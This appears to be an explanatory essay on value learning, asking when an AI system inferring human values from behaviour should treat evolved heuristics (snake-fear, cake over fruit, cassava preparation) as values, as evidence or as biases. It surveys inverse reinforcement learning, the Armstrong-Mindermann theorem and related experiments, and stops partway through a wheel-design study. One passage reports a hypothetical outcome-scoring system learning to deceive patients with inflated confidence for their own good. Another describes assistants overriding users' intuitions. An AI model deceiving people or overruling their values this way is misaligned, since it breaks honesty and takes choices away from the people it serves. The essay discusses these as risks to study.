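# Learning human values that are evolved heuristics: when to correct an intuition and when to preserve it

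## Value learning and three ways to read a human intuition

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from their choices, judgments or feedback, instead of having its designers write the values in by hand. The usual reason for this approach is that nobody can write the values down. The forum post *training human models is an unsolved problem* compares the task to writing out how a person judges whether a picture contains a cat, which people do without effort but cannot explain. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, adds that there is no satisfactory definition of human values, so designers do not quite know what the system should learn. Another difficulty is that many human choices and judgments come from quick rules of thumb. Some of these are very old and spread because they helped overall, even though they often misfired.

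A hiker sees a coiled rope beside the trail and jumps back, then recognises the rope, laughs and walks on. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) use almost the same case in *The evolution of error*: people sometimes mistake sticks for snakes, which is harmless, but rarely mistake snakes for sticks, which can be fatal. Gallup and Wozny (2024) cite conditioning experiments in which people easily learned to fear things that threatened survival during human evolution, and were slow to lose the fear afterwards. Suppose the hiker carries an AI assistant that plans routes, gives warnings and learns from what the hiker does. The assistant has recorded the jump and must interpret it.

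### What a value learner has to work with

Most data for value learning are observed choices, comparisons between answers, or stated judgments. The hiker could supply all three kinds, and they would conflict with each other.

For observed choices the standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. The system watches what a person does and looks for a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes, that would make sense of the behaviour. Since people do not always pick the best option, designers usually allow for some noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way of doing so, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c grows with the exponential of its expected utility:

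P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The parameter β measures how reliably the person takes the better option. At zero, choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always chooses the best option. With two options and β at 1, a utility gap of 1 gives the better option a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. A value learner uses the same relationship to infer how strong a preference is from how often the person acts on it. If the hiker jumps away from 95 ropes in 100, the system infers a gap of about 3 in favour of being somewhere else, which is a strong dislike of ropes. The model allows for mistakes, but only ones that become rarer as the utility gap grows, whereas the hiker makes the same mistake nearly every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that human departures from the best choice are systematic and that a noise term does not capture them.

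The calculation also assumed that the hiker saw a rope. De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives a supermarket version of the problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. If the system already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation, but the system must have learned that from something other than this choice. Evans and colleagues (2015) therefore argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that designers must build in assumptions about how preferences relate to what the system observes. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is more confident and concludes that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself. However, it is about social preferences, which researchers have mostly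 studied in games, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and can explain them to the player. On a trail, no one sets the payoffs or explains them to the hiker.

Today's chatbots learn human values mainly from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person marks the better of two answers, and training pushes the system towards the kind of answer that people mark. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, call this the dominant technical form of alignment with human values. Rules of thumb affect these comparisons too. Kazeev and Phan write that raters who lack expertise in a subject judge answers by fluency, confidence and length. Similarly, the hiker's assistant might offer two routes and ask which looks better, and a photograph with something coiled in the grass could sway the hiker's choice.

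Another source of evidence is what people say about themselves. The hiker, when asked at home, reports no objection to ropes. Such statements are often the best evidence available, but they can be incomplete or unstable. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) records the complaint that value questionnaires are incomplete and insensitive to context, and its method instead combines people's choices with the reasons they write down for them. Statements also vary with the moment. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, gives the example of people who say they want healthy food when they are relaxed but demand greasy food under stress. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, asks researchers to stop treating behaviour, preference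 and value as interchangeable. What people do may not be what they want, and what they want may differ between an impulsive moment and a reflective one.

### Heuristics and the word "adaptive"

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses little information and gives a usable answer most of the time. A traveller in a strange town who picks the fullest restaurant is using one. The hiker's rule is roughly to get away from anything long and coiled on the ground before looking to see what it is.

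A heuristic is net-adaptive if it helped reproduction more than it hurt it across the situations that shaped it, even if it often failed in single cases. Disgust at food that smells off is a likely example. It wastes edible meals, but over many generations it probably prevented enough poisonings to outweigh the waste. Johnson and colleagues stress that selection acts on a rule's net effect on fitness, which does not always increase with accuracy or the amount of food gathered. They compare such rules to a smoke alarm, which its makers deliberately set to go off at burnt toast because missing a fire would be far worse than a false alarm.

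Some intuitions also have a compact rationale, a short principle that implies their verdicts, even on new cases. For example, friends who feel that each person should pay for what they ordered can work out what a latecomer owes for a single dessert, even if they had never considered latecomers. Human values as a whole do not seem to have such a rationale. De Font-Reaulx notes that people's values would be fairly easy to predict if they were exactly proportional to pleasure and pain, but that people value fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech and the preservation of the tiger, which have nothing obvious in common. Particular attitudes can still follow from more basic ones. Without seeing a stranger run from a scorpion, we can infer that the stranger does not want one in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health and bodily integrity. The hiker's wish not to be bitten follows in the same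 way, but a dislike of ropes does not follow from anything else the hiker is known to care about.

"Adaptive" has three meanings in this subject, and an argument can shift from one to another without anyone noticing.

"Adaptive" can mean good for reproduction in the past. Many philosophers of biology reserve the noun "adaptation" for this historical sense. Lewens, in *Adaptation*, quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who defines an adaptation for a task as a trait that became common through selection because it helped with that task. "Adaptive" can also mean good for reproduction now, whatever the trait's history. The human appendix is an adaptation that is no longer adaptive in this second sense. As Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) explain in *Sex and Death*, it evolved to house bacteria that break down cellulose, which humans no longer need to digest. Finally, people call a habit adaptive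 when it is good for the person, meaning that it helps with what that person cares about. Contraception is adaptive in this third sense because it serves its users' aims very well, even though it lowers the number of children they have.

Calling a heuristic net-adaptive is a claim only about past reproduction. It does not imply that jumping at ropes helps the hiker leave more descendants today or makes for a better walk. However, Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, argue that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by methods that scholars developed for modern goals, such as producing scientific knowledge or understanding markets. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the hiker's rule stupid, but it is less useful to an assistant whose user wants help with modern goals.

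### Three readings of the jump

On the target reading, the jump shows something that the hiker values, and the system should learn that value as it is. The assistant therefore helps the hiker avoid ropes, planning walks away from the climbing crag and the boat landing and warning about the tow rope in the car park. This seems absurd because the hiker would disown the preference at once. It seems less absurd for attitudes that people stand by but cannot explain, and some people defend taking evolved attitudes as the target. The forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes defining human values as whatever evolved adaptations humans have about outcomes. Its examples include a liking for flowers, parks, truth, honesty and freedom within limits.

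On the evidence reading, the jump is a noisy measurement of something else, most plausibly a wish not to be bitten. The noise includes both random error and systematic bias, and the jump is heavily biased towards seeing snakes. The assistant now ignores ropes and attends to snakes. It checks which species live along the route, suggests boots and recommends a detour around a rocky slope where vipers bask. But it cannot tell from the jump how long a detour the hiker would accept, or whether the hiker minds bites or snakes themselves. If it assumed the hiker minded only bites, it would give the wrong help to someone who cannot bear the sight of a harmless grass snake.

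The mismatch reading concerns the rule that produced the jump. An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that worked in the environment that shaped it works badly in a changed one. Ireland has no native snakes, so on an Irish trail the rule has nothing to detect, but it can still cause harm because a hiker who leaps backwards on a narrow ledge could fall. An assistant there might tell the hiker that the country has no native snakes or, if the hiker wants, help weaken the reaction through repeated harmless encounters. In the Arizona desert, the assistant would leave the reaction alone.

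Under both the evidence and mismatch readings, the assistant does not take the jump at face value. Under the evidence reading, it serves the wish behind the jump and can leave the hiker's reflexes as they are, whereas under the mismatch reading it has to judge the reflex and may end up trying to change the hiker. More recordings of the hiker jumping would not show which reading is right, because different values can produce the same behaviour.

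The hiker sees the mistake about the rope within a second and can say what it was. Davey reports a harder case from Evans, in which someone who has promised to clean the house gets a last-minute offer to party with a friend and cannot resist. Evans asks whether this is a bias or the value of living for the moment, and says that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot decide. If the choice itself is the target, an assistant should pass on more such invitations. If the choice is evidence of a wish for company, the assistant could arrange for the person to see the friend on a day when the house is already clean. If it comes from a tendency to favour immediate rewards, which was useful when the future was less secure, the assistant might help the person keep the promise. Unlike the hiker, the person may have no settled opinion, even the next morning, about which description is correct.

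### What a wrong reading costs

A system that preserves a bias amplifies it, and a system that corrects a value destroys it.

If the jump is a bias and the assistant follows the target reading, it steers the hiker away from ropes. The hiker then misses the harmless encounters that might have reduced the fear, and the assistant records more and more walks without ropes, which seem to confirm its reading. Lerman describes this loop on social media, where an algorithm trained on people's behaviour selects what they see and so influences what they do next. Fast, heuristic responses are more frequent and more consistent than considered ones, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns them most easily. One of Lerman's examples is prestige bias, the tendency to attend to and copy successful people, which was an efficient way to learn skills in ancestral groups. On a platform full of idealised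 bodies, the same tendency draws adolescents to images that make them unhappy with their own bodies, and the algorithm responds to their attention by showing them more of these images.

Lerman acknowledges that how much harm this does is still disputed. There is better evidence for the loop itself. In the MusicLab experiment, participants rated unknown songs listed in order of earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, with little relation to its quality as measured by a control group. The experiment shows that feedback can turn small early differences into large ones. It did not test an evolved bias like the hiker's, and a system that learned once and never acted on its user would not create the loop.

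The opposite error, correcting an intuition that should be preserved, is harder to notice. Imagine an assistant that treats every impulsive evening with friends as weakness of will and holds back the invitations. If it succeeds, its user will keep more promises but become less spontaneous, and later data won't show the loss because the behaviour that would have revealed it has stopped. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* raises the same worry on a larger scale. In a debunking argument, a belief loses its justification because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Evolutionary arguments of this type support drastic revisions to human values, and Dale and Saad propose using them as a test, since a system that becomes unaligned in response to them is probably open to other alignment failures. Kazeev and Phan describe a less obvious risk. A system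 that scores itself on outcomes would discover that inflated confidence in a treatment helps patients stick to it, and would learn to deceive people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan would therefore make honesty a constraint that no good outcome can outweigh.

Kazeev and Phan nonetheless want designers to withhold many human preferences from AI systems. They argue that evolution and culture shaped human values for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, which left them poorly suited to running large technological societies. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* starts from much the same history but treats evolved values as what AI systems should learn. It expects trouble with values that no longer fit, such as the love of sugar and fat. An AI system could respect the craving and let people eat themselves to death. It could also serve the values people would have if evolution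 had fitted them to present conditions, look for a compromise, or invent better appetite drugs. The paper concedes that evolutionary psychology gives no real answer about which of these to choose.

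## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a value

Evans's remark about the party invitation, that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot distinguish a bias from a value, applies well beyond that example. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation is compatible with any values. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not help.

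### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two parts. The reward R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and stands for what the person wants. The planner p takes a reward and returns a policy π, which is a full list of what the person does in each situation. All of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will belongs to the planner. In symbols,

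p(R) = π

and an observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so any remaining uncertainty cannot come from a shortage of data.

Suppose someone plans every morning to have fruit that evening, but eats cake every night. Three accounts of what this person wants predict exactly the same behaviour. Most people would say that the person wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation, so the reward favours fruit and the planner fails at night. Alternatively, the person may want cake, and the planner fails in the morning by misjudging what the evening will be like. Or there may be no mistake, and the person enjoys both making wholesome plans and eating cake.

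The theorem generalises this by showing that for every policy π and every reward R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. For example, the person who plans to eat fruit and then eats cake could care only about tidy bookshelves and be very bad at pursuing them. To learn the reward from behaviour, an observer must therefore already know something about the planner.

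Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards partly ambiguous, but those ambiguities are milder. Some are harmless, such as whether every reward has been doubled, because doubling changes no choices. Others disappear if the observer can watch a perfect chooser in enough different environments. Watching an imperfect chooser in more environments need not help, because a planner that ignores its reward can fit any record of behaviour, which leaves the reward undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

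### Three explanations that fit perfectly

Some compatible pairs can be built from any policy but are useless as accounts of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Here are three for the person with the fruit and the cake.

| Planner and reward | Reward for each action | How the person chooses | What an assistant serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 for everything | By reflex, whatever the reward | Anything, since every outcome scores 0 |
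| Greedy planner, reward for doing whatever the person does | Plan fruit 1, plan cake 0; eat cake 1, eat fruit 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward | Help the person plan fruit and eat cake |
| Anti-greedy planner, the same reward negated | Plan fruit −1, plan cake 0; eat cake −1, eat fruit 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Get the person to plan cake and eat fruit |

With the indifferent planner, the person wants nothing; with the greedy planner, the person never makes a mistake; and with the anti-greedy planner, everything the person does is a mistake. The greedy pair extends the target reading of the hiker's jump to every act, treating each one as the expression of a value.

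A richer record of behaviour would not rule this pair out, because a system that assumes perfect choice can always add another distinction to the reward to make the person's choices look rational. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that an assistant should not conclude from seeing someone eat a slice of cake that they are indifferent to their health. Filan objected that a person can care about a long life and still eat cake, and that the assistant would also see the person fasten a seatbelt. Shah answered that a system which assumes perfect choice would then infer that people mind dying in violent accidents but do not mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

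The anti-greedy pair is one case of a construction that works for any explanation. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same policy. The sensible explanation is that the person wants health and slips at night. The same behaviour also fits a person who wants ill health, mistakenly plans to eat fruit every morning, and acts correctly on that goal at night.

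How much could an assistant lose by picking the wrong pair? Armstrong and Mindermann measure the loss by regret, the gap between the best total reward the person could have had and the total that the assistant's policy actually brings. For any policy a that the assistant might follow,

max over R of Reg(a, R) ≥ ½ · (the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward)

A single choice shows where the half comes from. Suppose the assistant must serve either fruit or cake. If it serves fruit, the person might value fruit at −1 and cake at 1, which gives a regret of 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average from that person, which gives a regret of 1. No other way of choosing has a lower worst-case regret. The worst case covers all rewards, including ones nobody would take seriously, so the bound does not predict how badly a real assistant would do. A NeurIPS reviewer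 of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound in 2017, and advised giving more weight to the paper's argument about simplicity.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Absurd hypotheses often fit the data, and scientists usually discard them in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach using Kolmogorov complexity, the most general measure of simplicity they know. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

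Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum. The indifferent planner is a program for the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. In the greedy pair, the reward is the same program plus a check that returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 if it does not, and the planner searches for the action with the highest reward. Negating a pair takes two minus signs, so the sensible account and its negation have almost the same length.

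The argument also requires the sensible account to be longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture and support with informal arguments. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In anchoring experiments, for instance, people's bids for goods followed the last digits of their social security numbers, and the account would have to include an explanation of why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's biases therefore contains information about the person who wrote it, and that information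 can't be obtained from the behaviour.

Armstrong later summarised the point in a forum post, writing that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. In the fruit and cake example, we can observe two yes-or-no facts, about what the person plans and what the person eats. An account that also covers whether the plan was a mistake, and whether the meal was, contains four. Even a lifetime of behaviour, which may hold far more information than a rough theory of someone's aims, can be explained more briefly by assuming that the person always did exactly what they wanted than by separating their aims from their mistakes.

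The argument has a gap because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. In that language, choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum have short programs, and concede that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. A NeurIPS reviewer criticised an earlier draft for setting no upper limit on the constants but expected the central claim to hold. The gap matters more to the mathematics than to a designer, who would already have to know which pair was right to build the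 special language.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would still allow a nonsensical explanation in which the mornings are pure reflex and the nights are pure desire.

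### Normative assumptions and the price of chocolate

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which cannot be learned by observing behaviour. They briefly consider treating biases as optimal for our ancestors' environments, but object that this would equate human goals with evolution's. Armstrong later looked for better assumptions in a series of forum posts.

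*Three anchorings* compares three ways of changing what people will pay for chocolates. In the first, people start by considering the last two digits of their social security number as a price. In the second, the vendor is very rude. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other disgusting. Each time, changing a single detail changes the price. Armstrong expects almost everyone to call the effect of the digits a bias, and hardly anyone to say the same about the effect of taste. Armstrong also expects disagreement about the rude vendor, because the rudeness doesn't change the chocolates but some people think manners should count. Only the effect of the digits on the price comes from an experiment.

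Another of the posts, *Normative assumptions*, describes a case where the whole exchange, insults included, is broadcast publicly. Paying the rude vendor less now looks rational, because the buyer's reputation is at stake. Armstrong argues that rationality consists of logic plus a theory of what should not matter. It doesn't surprise us when someone prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because we think the time of day may properly affect appetite. The person who plans to eat fruit but eats cake at night also changes preference with the time of day. Whether that is a failure depends on whether nightfall is a good enough reason to want something else, and we cannot determine that from a record of meals.

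Even losing money indefinitely does not necessarily prove a bias. Economists often demonstrate irrationality with a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the person poorer. A commenter on *Normative assumptions* points out that someone might enjoy the trades, as other people pay repeatedly for a pleasure. To call the trading a bias, we need a view about what kinds of things people care about.

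Armstrong has also tried to define the difference between a bias and a value formally, using what happens inside the agent. In Armstrong's example, an agent watches a film clip and then names a price for a bar of chocolate. In one clip, someone spins a wheel that stops at £0.01 or £100, and the agent offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In the other, someone bites into the bar and reveals whether it has nuts, and the agent offers £1 without nuts and £3 with them. An outside observer would see the same effect in both cases, a change in the offer from £1 to £3 depending on what the clip showed.

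The agent has a modeller, which works out what the situation involves, and an assessor, which sets a price. Both receive the clip. When the bar has nuts, the modeller passes this on to the assessor as relevant. It does not pass on the number on the wheel, but the number still shifts the price because the assessor also receives the clip. Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that a detail the modeller passes on can express a preference, while a detail that shifts the price without being passed on is a bias. A second agent could behave identically but have a modeller that passes on the number and leaves out the nuts. For this agent, the number would express a preference and the nuts would be a bias. Armstrong accepts this conclusion but would not call such an agent human.

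Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the same idea with a poker hand. Alice has very strong cards, Bob is betting with great confidence, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his manner that she will lose. Someone who could read her reasoning as a computer program could tell these apart, because one program uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. But nobody can yet read a brain this way, and even someone with the program must trust that its labels mean what they appear to mean.

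The model of the chocolate buyer works well for anchoring but is harder to apply to evolved intuitions, many of which probably influence people without ever appearing in their picture of the situation. Someone may feel that it would be wrong to sell a dead parent's letters but be unable to say why. If that feeling influences them the way the wheel influences the buyer, the assumption would class it as a bias, even if they stood by it.

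Regret is another candidate. If the person with the cake says at midnight "I shouldn't have eaten that", an assistant could assume that such statements are true. In Armstrong's example, someone who receives a sword or a phone by chance is pleased with the sword but complains about the phone. If the complaints are truthful, the person prefers the sword. But this does not show that the person is rational. Someone who wanted the sword, meant to lie about it and always did the opposite of what they intended would say the same things. If the person also keeps trying to get the sword, and simpler explanations are given more weight, the ordinary account that they want the sword and act rationally starts to look more likely. But people also express regret out of politeness or guilt, and a rule that lists all the exceptions soon becomes as complicated as the biases it was meant to identify.

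### Learning the biases from data

A designer could try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each maze carried a reward or a penalty. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others saw only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed.

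Two more demonstrators had hyperbolic discounting, a bias that makes a small reward hard to resist once it is close. People with this bias prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but may take the $100 when day 30 arrives. One of the two discounters walked into temptation and stayed there, while the other foresaw it and took a longer, more dangerous path to avoid it. Each of the six demonstrators also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

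The researchers used a neural network to model how the demonstrator plans. They gave the system 8,000 demonstrations and scored each reward it inferred by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it. They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes. That assumption was not enough, because it also fits a planner that always does its worst. One method therefore gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, so that it could learn the demonstrator's biases from those and use them to infer the rewards for the rest. The other method assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the demonstrations.

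| What the system assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Plans perfectly apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Same planner in every maze, true rewards known for 7,000 | 89.5% |
| Same planner in every maze, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner in every maze, nothing more | 2.6% |

The system that made no further assumptions also predicted behaviour best. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, this system predicted 72 per cent of the moves in new mazes, against 62 to 64 per cent for the systems that had known rewards or started near the optimum. Its planner and reward reproduced the behaviour together, but the reward was useless on its own. A developer who tested these systems only on their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that was worst at learning the reward.

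Learning the biases therefore worked once the researchers supplied an assumption that could not be inferred from the behaviour. It also lost some reward, because a neural network only approximates good planning. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87 and 86 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the gain from learning biases, but their figures support learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact algorithm scored 96 per cent or more with most of the biased demonstrators, but only 8.7 per cent with one whose sole fault was noise, and it averaged 72 per cent over all twelve.

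No real people took part, and each simulated person had the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues think real people probably have different biases for different tasks, because they use different rules of thumb. If so, knowing how someone overreacts to snakes would not help an assistant interpret how they respond to invitations. Shah later told Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour alone and then optimising it would not work.

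### Assuming a planner and getting it slightly wrong

Most researchers who infer rewards assume a planner, usually one that chooses well apart from noise. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the two fields, that economists do much the same. The approach can be very useful. One system they describe learned travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Travellers mostly want to arrive and often know the roads, so modelling them as slightly noisy experts may be fairly accurate.

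Assuming a particular planner removes much of the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, if we know how the environment responds and how much the person discounts the future, noisily optimal behaviour determines the reward except for a term that depends on the situation and not on the choice. However, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the policy is always one of the rewards that fit. If someone eats cake on nine nights in ten and fruit on the tenth, this reward gives cake about −0.1 and fruit about −2.3. It closely resembles the greedy pair's reward for doing whatever the person does.

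The assumed planner is also never quite right, and small errors in it can be serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the model is even slightly wrong about the discount rate, or about how the world responds to actions, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5 in the inferred reward. Models with noise tolerate some other errors, but a model of perfect choice tolerates none. These results are worst cases, and a typical error could be much smaller. But the standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while much research suggests that they discount hyperbolically. The assistant would therefore be wrong about how the person with the cake discounts the future,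 which determines whether the cake was a lapse.

Later work examines other ways a model of choice can mislead. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers a system that learns safe driving from an expert it wrongly models as noisy, and derives a lower bound on the worst-case error that holds even with infinite data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that when people choose something partly for its later benefits, a standard method can mistake those benefits for the appeal of the thing itself. For example, an assistant could conclude from the morning plans that its user loves fruit, and keep buying it after the user has found a better way to stay healthy.

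Two other papers replace part of the usual model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models how limited attention affects choice, so that a system can estimate attention-related biases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows a person's way of choosing to change over time, and uses weaker assumptions than noisy optimality. Both may bring the model closer to real people, but they still have to assume something about how wants turn into actions.

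### Whether people's shared model is enough

The most promising reply to Armstrong and Mindermann starts from how easily people infer what others want and how rational they are. Nearly everyone concludes that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is angry, and expects drunk people to be worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong suggests that these judgments tend to agree because people judge others with much the same mental machinery that they use on themselves. A designer could then adopt the normative assumption that one person's view of another is good evidence of the other's wants and rationality. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a system that has only behaviour to go on and no reason to trust anyone's interpretation of it.

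This would probably deal with the price that follows a social security number and the hiker who jumps at a rope, but it is less clear how well it would work in other cases. Armstrong hopes that a system could learn the general idea of a bias from a few labelled examples, but worries that hindsight bias, racial bias and the illusion of control resemble neither anchoring nor each other. The labels also come from people. *Normative assumptions* observes that if some people mark where others are lying or biased, the judgment just depends on the markers' own biases. A system could instead compare what someone does with what the same person approves of, and treat differences as signs of bias. For the person who eats cake but approves of fruit, this assumes that their approval reflects what they value more accurately than their eating does.

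The reply is weakest for intuitions that almost everyone has. If people judge each other using the same inherited mental processes, they will also share the faults in those processes, and they won't find them by checking whether they agree. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, and that people are partly blind to their own. The hiker's mistake is easy to label because a second look shows that the snake was a rope. Many moral intuitions cannot be checked this way, so a system that relied on agreement would count them as values whether or not they were mistakes.

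## Values without a compact rationale, and the case for learning them as they are

An assistant has little to go on when its user refuses to sell a dead parent's letters and cannot say why. Even if nearly everyone else would refuse too, they could all be making the same mistake. It helps to ask why the user can't give a reason, because different explanations call for different responses from the assistant. The refusal may not follow from any short principle, it may follow from one the user never learned, or it may have a short evolutionary explanation that has nothing to do with why the user keeps the letters.

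### Three explanations for a missing reason

A compact rationale must let someone judge new cases as well as old ones, so a list of past verdicts does not qualify. A label such as "disrespectful" qualifies only if someone could use it to sort acts without relying on the intuition again.

The owner's feeling about the letters may have no compact rationale. The owner might give them to a museum but not sell them to it, sell the envelopes for their stamps, and show the letters to a biographer but not to a neighbour. The shortest accurate description of these choices may be about as long as a list of them. Writers on AI safety use the term "complexity of value" for the general claim that human preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program would reproduce them.

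Alternatively, a rationale may exist that the owner does not know. Suppose the family once lost a field because it could not produce an old letter in court, and the rule against selling letters outlived everyone who remembered the case. The principle "keep whatever might prove a claim" implies the rule. It also implies that a certified copy would do and that nobody needs to keep the birthday cards.

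Attachment to dead relatives may have evolved as a side effect of the attachment that made people care for living ones, who shared their genes. This explanation is short, but it is not the owner's reason for keeping the letters. It isn't a rationale either, because acting on it would lead to the wrong choices. For example, an owner who aimed to spread the family's genes would sell the letters at once to pay for a niece's fertility treatment.

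If the assistant discovered the court case, it could tell the owner and offer to make copies. If it discovered only the reproductive explanation, it would know more about the owner's ancestors but have no reason to recommend a sale. If there were no rationale to discover, it could only keep asking about particular cases.

### Bitter cassava and a faster wheel

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans owe their success more to culture than to raw intelligence, gives the best-known example of a practice with an unknown rationale. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* retells its stories of European explorers who starved in unfamiliar country full of food.

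Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root that feeds more than 750 million people, but it contains compounds that release cyanide when someone crushes or chews it. The bitter varieties are the most toxic. Amazonian cooks grind the root, rinse and squeeze the pulp, and then dry or cook it. The Conversation's *Cassava* explains that the water releases more of the poison and squeezing rinses it away. Tukanoan women in the north-west Amazon spend about a quarter of their day on this work, according to a passage from Henrich in the MetaFilter post *Cassavas*. Henrich asks what would happen if a self-reliant mother dropped the steps that seemed unnecessary. She would save hours of dull work and her family would feel fine, because chronic cyanide poisoning can take years or decades to show.

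An assistant that learned from this mother's choices would learn to skip the steps. If it asked her neighbours why they follow them, it might hear only that this is how people prepare cassava. Yet the rationale is very short, which is to remove the cyanide. It also covers new cases: a variety with little cyanide needs less work, and a machine could replace the hours of labour if it removed as much poison.

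The cooks may not follow the whole practice blindly. Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* points out that the early steps have obvious effects, because they make the root less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. Only the last step, in which the cassava rests for a few days, removes a residue that nobody would notice. Farmers may also have a plain reason to grow such a poisonous crop, since Dufour (2017), in *Toxic Varieties of Manioc in Amazonia*, suggests that the more toxic varieties yield more, which a farmer could easily observe. So in Henrich's example, people may be unaware of the rationale for only one step of a practice they otherwise understand fairly well.

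*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) gives cleaner experimental evidence that people can improve a technology without understanding it. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by moving four weights along its spokes. According to CNRS, the French research agency, the wheel goes faster when the weights are closer to the axle and accelerates more when its centre of mass is higher. Participants formed chains in which later members built on the settings of earlier ones. The researchers tested their understanding by asking them to predict the faster wheel in each of ten pairs. Five pairs differed in the weights' distance from the axle, and five differed in the centre of mass.

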